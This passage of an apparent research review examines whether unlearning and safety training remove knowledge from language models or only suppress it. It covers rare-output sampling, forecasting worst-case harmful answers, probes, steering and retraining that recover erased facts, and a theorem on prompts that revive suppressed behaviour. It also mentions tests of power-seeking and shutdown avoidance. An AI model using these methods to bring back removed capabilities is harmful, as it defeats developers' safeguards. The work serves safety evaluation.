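Rare correct answers are much better evidence when the facts are hard to guess. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for the seven-digit codes that a medical database assigns to symptoms, then trained it on those codes. The model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn codes it had got right in at least one of 50 samples before training, and 11.4 to learn the others. The difference remained after they controlled for how often the codes appear in the medical literature.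 The occasional correct answers therefore seem to have reflected weakly stored knowledge, since a lucky guess wouldn't make a code easier to learn. A test of unlearning would be more informative if it asked about facts like these, because even one correct answer would be hard to attribute to chance.

### Scores far below the control

Reisizadeh and colleagues aim for zero leakage, and their training method, RULE, comes close, scoring 0.041 at k = 128. The retrained control scores 0.622, so if the goal is instead to match the control, RULE reduces leakage much too far.

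The score may be this low because the model was damaged. After NPO on WMDP, it often produced gibberish, which contains no information. Given "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it 94% of the time.

The model may instead give sensible answers but avoid the true one. In the example with 20 plausible genres, a model that only ever names the other 19 must contain information about which genre to avoid. Limiting a model to one guess per question doesn't remove this problem. The control's single greedy answer was right on 8.3% of questions, whereas RULE's model leaked in only 0.1% of its samples. If the wrong answers from RULE's model were as plausible as the control's, the model would be avoiding the correct ones.

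RULE's training could well teach a model to avoid correct answers, because it repeatedly collects them from the model and penalises them. The model did well on the authors it was meant to remember, so it wasn't broken in general. But a tester would have to read its answers about the authors it was meant to forget to tell avoidance from refusal or nonsense. Avoidance should worry a developer who has promised to delete someone's data, because it depends on the information that was supposed to be gone.

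### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

Drawing thousands of samples for every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered model q, and correct for the change:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)\right]$$

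Here π is the model under test, and h(y) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the alteration makes 5,000 times more likely counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights.

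A released model will also receive far more prompts than anybody can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of these prompts will be. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, which is the behaviour probability for that query. They convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggest that for the highest scores log S(ψ) is close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

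−log p for the worst query therefore shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the first two rows of this table come from a test of 1,000 queries and lie on the fitted line, the line predicts the other three rows.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
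| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The developers in this example would probably see no unwanted answers in their test, but in a million queries they could expect one query that produces an unwanted answer one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their predictions of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error in the probability was 0.05.

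Most of the tests on dangerous substances used the likelihood of one fixed harmful sentence in place of the probability of the behaviour, because it takes little compute to calculate. If training has lowered the likelihood of that sentence but not of its paraphrases, the forecast will be too low. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of about a factor of 1.5. This version takes more compute, but importance sampling could make it practical.

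The forecasts also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested them only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, using the probability that a reply starts with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models.

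The forecast fails when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Suppression could easily create this situation, because training may lower the behaviour's probability on every common kind of prompt but miss a few unusual ones. Testing the common kinds would then reveal little about the unusual ones.

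### Prompts and answers that sampling misses

A low probability on one prompt doesn't guarantee a low probability on another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in eight million. They then had another model reword the question 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. The chance of a harmful answer was 28% for one rewording.

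Any overall figure therefore depends on the choice of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and their estimates varied substantially with how they generated prompts. They warn against reading such estimates as rates in real use.

Testing a model on real conversations gives a better idea of how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it now tests new models this way before release. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they take conversations with an earlier model, keep the opening of each and have the new model write the next reply. Eshra and colleagues point out that this method too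 loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

Sampling also can't detect knowledge that the model almost never expresses. If training has cut the chance that the model starts an answer to one in a trillion, a billion samples have a 0.1% chance of including that answer, even if the model could finish it perfectly once started. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the data to be forgotten close to zero, yet the models' internal representations differed from those of models retrained without that data far more than the retrained models differed from one another.

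## Do the model's internals still hold what its outputs no longer show?

Sampling shows only what a model sometimes writes. Anyone with access to its weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and test whether they still contain information missing from the answer.

### How a probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Each layer adds something to this list, and after the last layer the model multiplies the result by an output matrix to get the logits. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read something out of the hidden states at one layer, while the language model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state h and turns it into a probability:

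$$P(\text{label} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ is again the logistic function, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probe does well on examples outside its training set, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

A generative probe produces an answer token by token, whereas a linear probe only chooses between labels that researchers supply. To build a generative probe, researchers feed hidden states from a middle layer into a new output matrix and train that matrix to produce the right tokens.

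If a probe succeeds, somebody with access to the activations could extract the information in the same way. That doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that the information came from the data developers wanted to remove. Sometimes a probe's success shows very little. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) found that a linear probe could always tell one memorised text from one paraphrase simply from their wording.

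A probe's failure is even harder to interpret, because another kind of probe might succeed and because the result depends on how the test material is worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes and small three-layer networks to tell true statements from false ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, both did so almost perfectly at first, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their scores fell as the researchers added typos, rearranged clauses or translated the statements, even though they trained new probes on the altered statements. An auditor who uses oddly worded prompts to test whether a fact has been removed might therefore get a low score from a model that still holds it. The scores fell as the statements' perplexity rose, but the experiment changed the text and not the model, so it doesn't show that training a model to assign a text lower probability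 would weaken its internal representation of the facts.

### Toxic neurons that DPO leaves in place

The founding study of this kind is by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They examined GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with a block of 4,096 neurons in each. Every neuron has two vectors, a key k and a value v, and the block adds

$$\sum_i g(h \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

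to the hidden state, where g is an activation function that is close to zero for negative inputs. The key determines when a neuron fires, and the value determines which tokens it then makes more likely.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 500,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. They looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights. The tokens these vectors promoted most were largely swear words and insults. Subtracting one of the vectors from the last hidden state reduced the average toxicity of GPT-2's replies to provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

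DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations reduced toxicity further, to 0.208. Yet every weight vector, including those of the toxic neurons, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The toxic neurons fired less because small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the hidden state away from their keys. If h · k was 2 before training and the offset lowers it to −0.1, the neuron stops firing although neither of its vectors has changed. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the changes this small and spread out.

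They then multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten in the DPO-trained model. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed. They concluded that DPO bypasses the capability without removing it.

The near-identical weights are, on their own, weak evidence that the model kept the capability. Tiny weight changes altered the model's behaviour, so they might also be enough to disable a capability. The scaling experiment is stronger evidence, because it shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text. But it doesn't show that DPO worked by suppressing them. Amplifying seven neurons may have added toxicity in a new way instead of reversing what the training did.

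In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in four models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked by silencing toxic neurons, this should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO does.

| Model | Original toxicity | Toxic neurons set to post-DPO levels | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
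|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

The rest of the effect was spread over the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed the hidden state less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more, leaving a net reduction. Part of this reduction came from neurons that push the hidden state away from toxicity and fired more strongly after DPO. When Yang and colleagues set all the neurons that had changed in the helpful direction to their post-DPO levels, they reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. These figures are high partly because the selection left out the neurons whose changes worked against the reduction.

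*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that DPO and NPO make small changes across many tokens and layers. The paper's erasure method makes larger changes, mostly in the deeper layers and at the toxic words.

So the bypass account is incomplete, but the toxic vectors remain. In all four of Yang and colleagues' models, the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. It is unclear how easily someone could reactivate them. Lee and colleagues restored toxicity by scaling seven keys, but only in GPT-2 medium, the model in which toxic neurons explained the most. Scaling keys might work less well in Llama or Gemma, where toxic neurons explain about 3%.

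### A signal that the output layer ignores

Hidden states can hold an answer that never shows in the output, and Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a theorem about how. It rests on a property of the softmax function. Adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

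Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 102, 101 and 100.

Let R be the last hidden state and W the output matrix, so that the logits are WR + b. Suppose there is a direction v for which every entry of Wv is the same number λ. Moving R a distance t along v adds tλ to every logit, so the output probabilities don't change. A model could store a year it no longer outputs along this direction, with t = 4 for 2004 and t = 5 for 2005. A probe that measured R along v would recover the year, but sampling the model's outputs never would.

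A real output matrix has far more tokens than dimensions, so an exact direction of this kind is unlikely to exist by chance. The theorem therefore also covers directions where the entries of Wv only lie within ε of a common number. Write S for the meaning of the right answer, Z for the next token the model produces and C for the context, which is the prompt plus the answer so far. Relative to its average, the position of R along v is μ_S + ζ, where μ_S is the mean position for answers with that meaning and ζ is noise with variance τ². Then

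$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. If μ_S follows a bell curve with variance 100 and the noise has variance 1, the hidden state carries at least 2.3 nats of information about the answer. If ε is 0.01, the output carries at most 0.01 nats. If ε is zero, the output carries no information about the answer, regardless of how much the hidden state contains.

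The second bound follows from the softmax step. Changing the meaning from s to s′ shifts every logit by the same constant, which the softmax cancels, plus an amount that can differ between logits but is at most ε|μ_s − μ_s′| in size. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions is then at most ε²(μ_s − μ_s′)²/2. Averaging this over pairs of meanings gives ε² Var(μ_S).

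The theorem assumes that the noise along v is Gaussian, and that both this noise and the rest of the hidden state are independent of the context and the answer. These conditions fit a real language model badly, because it normally computes R from the context without any randomness, so nothing in R can vary independently of the context. Once the context is known, a token drawn from the model therefore adds no information about the right answer, and the quantity in the second bound is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. The first bound requires meanings that vary continuously. For a finite list of possible answers, N is zero and the bound is vacuous.

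The softmax argument does not depend on any of these assumptions. It establishes that a model can fully retain what no longer appears in its outputs, but whether unlearning leaves models in that state has to be measured.

### Reading an answer out of a middle layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues used generative probes to measure what unlearned models still hold internally. For each model and each layer, they copied the model's output matrix and trained the copy to answer forget-set questions from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%.

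One question, based on a BBC news story in MUSE, is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer is 2005. A Llama-2 model trained with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 (of layers 0 to 31) gave 2005. Two models trained with variants of NPO answered 2000 and 2001, but the probes at layer 28 also gave 2005.

The couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was world news long before the articles in the forget set appeared, so a model that had never seen those articles might well hold the same year in its hidden states.

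Results on three benchmarks match the example. NPO reduced the MUSE score for reproducing news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, yet probes at several layers still recovered much of the text. On TOFU, the hidden states of almost all the unlearned models leaked more than their outputs did. On WMDP's questions about dangerous biology, models trained with gradient difference or NPO scored close to zero when they answered in their own words, but the probes recovered substantial content. RMU had looked robust in earlier work that applied linear probes to multiple-choice questions, but it did poorly here. A multiple-choice test can miss retained knowledge because a method can pass it by disrupting how the model ranks a few answer letters at a single position.

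A probe trained on forget-set answers might learn those answers itself, and testing it on unseen questions only partly rules this out. For Llama-2, the copied output matrix has about 131 million weights, which gives the probe ample capacity to memorise. Reisizadeh and colleagues also split TOFU's forget set by question rather than by author. If the split was random, the probe trained on about 16 of each author's 20 answers, which could help it predict the other four. Holding out whole authors would be a stricter test.

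A bigger problem is that Reisizadeh and colleagues compare each probe only with the original model and the unlearned model's own output, not with a retrained control. The retrained TOFU model leaked heavily under repeated sampling, so a probe would probably extract some answers from its hidden states too. Comparing a probe with the unlearned model's own output can't show how much of what the probe extracts came from the forget set, because the probe was trained on 320 answers of the right kind and the model's output layer was not.

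*Suppression is not Deletion* applied four unlearning recipes to code-writing models to make them stop using outdated library functions. Linear probes could still distinguish outdated from current usage as well as they could in the base model, which suggests that the training removed nothing the probes could detect. But the paper has the same gap, because it does not show how well the probes would do on a model that had never seen the outdated code.

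### A control that never memorised the text

Rupa and Andy's study has the most thorough controls. They trained a linear probe on several texts that a model had memorised, mainly software licences and standard web text, and on paraphrases it had not memorised. They then tested the probe on a held-out memorised text and its paraphrase. Recognising particular words doesn't help much on a held-out text, so the probe has to detect some general sign of memorisation. The probe can show that a model has memorised a text, but it can't recover the text's content.

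Texts can also differ in ways unrelated to memorisation. To measure this, Rupa and Andy had the probe separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Its accuracy was still about 0.8 in the middle layers of Mistral-7B, which researchers without this control could easily have attributed to memorisation. The probe was even more accurate for memorised texts. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small research model, its accuracy was 0.992 for memorised texts and 0.455 for the two sets of paraphrases.

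In an untrained copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, the gap between these two scores was on average nearly three-fifths as large as in the trained model. By the last layer, the gap had disappeared in the untrained copy but not in the trained model, so only the deeper layers give good evidence of memory.

Rupa and Andy trained a transformer of about 800,000 parameters to memorise nine short strings, so that they could compare an unlearned model with one that had never memorised them. They also trained a "clean" teacher model on the same prompts, but drew a new continuation each time so that it had nothing fixed to memorise. They then trained the first model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

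The probability that this student would recite a secret fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, and its perplexity on other text was almost the same as the teacher's. But the probe still reached 0.922 on the student, against 0.661 at best on the teacher. Imitating a model that had never memorised the strings changed what the student wrote without giving it the same internals, which counts as suppression by the standard of this comparison. A control is necessary because the probe scored well above 0.5 even on the teacher, which had memorised none of the strings.

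The evidence from ordinary unlearning of pretrained models is weaker. On Pythia-70M, NPO lowered the log-likelihood of memorised texts by 19 nats per token and left the probe's accuracy at 0.929. But the test used so few texts that probes trained on shuffled labels reach that accuracy about one time in twenty if researchers take the best of five layers.

An auditor also has to check the direction of a probe's errors, because a probe that is always wrong becomes perfect when its answers are reversed. After Rupa and Andy applied their own remedy, probe-geometry alignment, to Pythia-70M, a fresh probe scored zero at the last layer. Anyone who reported only that score would have concluded that the erasure was complete, even though the probe separated the two kinds of text perfectly.

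The model also may not use what the probe detects. Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction from the hidden states at one layer of Pythia-70M. The memorisation gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting the texts and lost at most 0.116 nats per token. The signal the probe had detected therefore did not produce the recitation, and it might survive unlearning as a harmless by-product.

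Another reason for caution with benchmarks such as TOFU is that they teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning, and these may look different inside the model from text memorised during pretraining. A probe trained on texts that Pythia-70M had memorised during pretraining did no better than chance on a secret that Rupa and Andy had added by fine-tuning. Findings about one kind of memory may therefore not apply to the other.

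### Where the change sits, and whether the model can use what remains

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether information left over after unlearning is still usable. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on it, then used DPO to make the models answer "I don't know" to questions about two of TOFU's 200 fictional authors. In Qwen, the hidden states before and after unlearning pointed in nearly the same direction through the early and middle layers. They diverged mainly in the last layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words of a particular language.

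This suggests that unlearning interferes with expressing a fact more than with retrieving it. But Xiang and colleagues warn that hidden states pointing in similar directions don't prove that a model is retrieving the same facts. Even unrelated questions had very similar hidden states by this measure, so it can miss real differences. They did find a difference when they plotted the hidden states along the two axes of greatest variation. The states for Chinese questions before and after unlearning were already clearly apart by layer 10.

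They also found that the unlearned model's hidden states didn't return to those of the base model, which had never seen the invented authors, and they took this as a sign of suppression. The base model is a poor control because it hadn't learned the 198 retained authors either. Its hidden states would have differed from the unlearned model's even if the unlearning had worked perfectly.

Xiang and colleagues' steering experiment is much more convincing. Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states, or subtracting one, while the model runs. They had a second copy of the model unlearn some of the other authors and calculated the average change in its hidden states. They then subtracted that change from the first unlearned model's hidden states at three successive layers.

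Unlearning had cut Qwen's score on English questions about the forgotten authors from 93% to about 3%, and steering reversed more than half of that drop. In Gemma, steering recovered about 90% of the unlearned knowledge. Random vectors of the same size recovered far less. The results were similar when the researchers used gradient ascent or NPO instead of DPO for unlearning.

The steering vector came from questions about other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing answers, as a probe might if it learned them in training. The model also wrote the answers with its own output layer, so it could still use the information. Guessing is unlikely to explain a recovery this large, since the retrained TOFU model in the sampling study seldom guessed right under greedy decoding.

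The recovery figures are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength by testing it on the forgotten questions. An outsider would also need a copy of the model from before the unlearning to calculate the steering vector. But a developer checking an unlearning method has that copy and could run the same test.

### A network small enough to take apart

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a tiny network that compresses 16 inputs into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. This avoids a problem with large models, where researchers have to infer what each activation means. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting one input, called B, while still reconstructing the other 15.

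A function replaces negative outputs with zero. Suppose B's score is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. If training adds a bias of −0.6, both results are negative and the output is always zero. Changing only the bias, to −0.2, gives 0.3 and zero, so the output distinguishes the two cases again.

The real networks behaved much like this when the researchers kept the first stage, the encoder, fixed. Across 100 networks, suppression reduced the AUROC for detecting B to 0.505, about chance. Restoring the old value of that single bias raised the AUROC to 0.815.

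Samanta and colleagues insist on also testing inputs that lack B, because a larger output doesn't by itself show that the detector has been recovered. Another of their interventions replaced B's negative scores with positive ones of the same size. This made the output much larger, but the output now tended to be higher when B was absent (AUROC 0.159). The same question remains for the toxic neurons in GPT-2, because Lee and colleagues measured the return of toxicity only on prompts chosen to provoke it. However, the steady perplexity on Wikipedia text suggests that the model had not become toxic everywhere.

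A fixed encoder preserves B's signal by construction, so the experiment that also trained the encoder is more informative. The table gives AUROC for 30 networks under each condition. The tree probe is a more flexible predictor built from many small decision trees.

| Encoder during suppression | After restoring the bias | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
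| Fixed | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Trained at the same rate as the rest | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |

With a trainable encoder, restoring the bias had no effect and the linear probe was close to chance, so an auditor relying on either would have concluded that B was gone. The tree probe still detected B, but the signal was so faint that noise at a tenth of the hidden numbers' usual size hid it.

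Training on the other 15 outputs was enough to cause this weakening, even with no penalty on B's own output. B shares the four hidden numbers with the other inputs, so its signal disturbs their reconstructions, and training reduces the disturbance by shrinking the signal. When the researchers set B to zero in the training inputs, it caused no disturbance, so its contribution to the hidden numbers stayed at full strength. If something similar happens in language models, training on retained material could weaken unwanted information, but only where that information interferes with the retained tasks.

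Samanta and colleagues warn that their study does not establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics as in their network. In the network, B is a known input that is statistically independent of the other inputs, whereas facts and habits in a language model are entangled.

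## Does the behaviour return under unusual prompts or after further training?

Sampling and probing mostly use ordinary questions and don't change the model's weights. But a user can write a very unusual prompt, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. If either brings the behaviour back, the earlier training may only have masked it.

### A theorem about prompts

An earlier calculation showed that a behaviour found in only 1% of texts becomes likely after a short opening that fits those texts better than the rest. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the same idea into a theorem about prompts. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

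$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The number α is the ill-behaved component's weight before any prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives new odds:

$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ therefore shifts the weight towards P₋, however small α was. The theorem needs three conditions:

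- α is above zero.
- P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), its average score is never above some negative number γ.
- The components stay distinguishable. However long a text from P₋ already is, its next sentence is on average more than β nats likelier under P₋ than under P₊.

Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and the number of sentences it needs is about

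$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Each sentence from P₋ adds at least β to the log-odds on average, so n sentences multiply the odds by e^(βn) or more. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence adds exactly 3 nats.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds multiplied by | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
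| 2 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 163,000 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 77% |
| 6 | 66 million | 98.5% |

Making the behaviour another thousand times rarer would add only 2.3 sentences. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add about 1.5.

### How well real models fit the theorem

Knowing that α is above zero means little by itself, though it is reasonable to assume, since a softmax never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. If α were e^(−10,000), the prompt in the example would need more than 3,300 sentences.

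The theorem depends mainly on the other two conditions. A model that behaved well after every possible prompt would have no component that met them. So the theorem applies only if such a component survives training, and it doesn't establish whether one does in any particular model. It also assumes that the prompt is evidence about which component is writing, whereas safety training scores only the answers. A trained model might respond to a prompt quite differently from what Bayes' rule would predict for a mixture of its old and new behaviour.

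In one artificial case, the behaviour rarely returned, even when the prompt contained examples of it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an invented language whose grammar has several interchangeable rules for writing each symbol. They then trained them further on text with half of the rules deleted. If the result were a mixture of the old model and a new one, a prompt containing deleted rules could only have come from the old model, so about half the rules in the continuation would be deleted ones too. Instead, nearly every rule within the continuation was one of those kept. This is evidence against the simplest kind of mixture, but the invented language is an unfavourable place to look for one, because using one deleted rule never made another more likely, as one insult does in human writing.

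Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract a true ill-behaved component from a real model, so as stand-ins they used copies of Llama 2 13B chat trained to show two unwanted traits. They estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 nats, which puts the starting weight α between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. On one trait, about three sentences were enough to shift the original model, close to what their fitted curve predicted.

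Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times smaller in the model before safety training. Training may therefore make a behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to pick out. If α is one in a hundred and β is 1, a prompt needs 4.6 sentences to make the behaviour as likely as not. If α is one in a million and β is 5, it needs 2.8 sentences, even though the behaviour starts out 10,000 times rarer. Wolf and colleagues present this effect of training as a conjecture, which is sensible because the evidence comes from stand-ins and covers two traits.

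### Prompts that people keep finding

People keep finding prompts that restore behaviour that safety training had suppressed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point to an unlearned model that largely resisted many automated attacks but failed against prompts that people wrote by hand. Many failed attempts to restore a behaviour are therefore only weak evidence that it has been removed.

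Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that training lowered the starting likelihood of harmful answers more than the rate at which context raised it. In the theorem's terms, α fell more than β. Training of this kind delays the behaviour's return but does not prevent it.

If the behaviour returns under an unusual prompt, the model can still produce it, but it isn't necessarily trying to. In the mixture picture, the model only continues the text in the way that best fits the prompt. The return is also not always evidence of stored knowledge, because a long prompt can supply some of the content.

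### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Testing removal with further training faces a similar objection, since a model that gives the right answers after retraining may have relearned them. Deeb and Roger designed a test to avoid this problem. Under their strict definition, unlearning has removed an answer only if the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 and not 1949, the weights should look the same, apart from chance, as they would have if the true answer had been 1949.

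Nobody can directly measure whether facts that a large model has unlearned are still in its weights, so Deeb and Roger tested this indirectly. They split a set of facts that a model had unlearned into two parts, T and V, chosen so that knowing the facts in T doesn't help anyone guess those in V. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. They then retrained the model on T alone and tested it on V. If the model can give the second date again after training on the first, that date must have been in the weights already.

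They used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic questions, and a thinned-out version of WMDP. In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, tuned so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. The measure was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on } V \text{ after retraining on } T}{\text{original model's accuracy on } V \text{ after the same retraining}}$$

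The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. Harsher unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions had four options and guessing alone would score 25%. If the original model scores 75%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 66%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores leaves 50 and 41, so the unlearned model has 82% of the original's knowledge. A model that had lost all of that knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 33%.

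Deeb and Roger got different results for invented birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it stayed below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T, so little hidden knowledge could remain in those two cases. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, would overstate how well unlearning methods work.

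The test can easily go wrong, as it did in an early draft. The birthday list accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and with that list, retraining seemed to recover the facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test detects facts known to be hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so unlearning didn't change the layers that had learned the facts. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. But they warn that the test could miss facts that a method has hidden one by one in different places. It also can't assess a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

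### The model that never learned it

Other experiments retrain the unlearned model on the material targeted for removal and record how quickly the model relearns it. Any model will learn Korean if trained on enough Korean text, so the speed means little without a comparison to a model that never learned the material and gets the same training.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made that comparison under nearly ideal conditions. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two models' predictions nearly matched. Realistic unlearning methods don't have such a good target to imitate.

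When both models were trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the control at every learning rate. The result was the same when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division and the retained skill was addition and subtraction. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same control, learned about as slowly as the control did. The faster learning therefore came from what remained in the old weights, not from the copying.

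This is the clearest evidence so far that a model's outputs can match those of a model that never learned something while its own weights still hold information about it. The probe results on a student that imitated a clean teacher support the same conclusion, but faster relearning also shows that the remaining information is useful in practice. However, the models were small, and half of the bilingual model's training data was in the language it had to forget, far more than the share of weapons chemistry in an ordinary training set.

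Similar traces remain even when nobody tries to erase what a model learned earlier. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model that had switched from German to another language relearned German faster than control models did. It lost that advantage when researchers replaced its earliest layers.

### Why harmless text can bring the answers back

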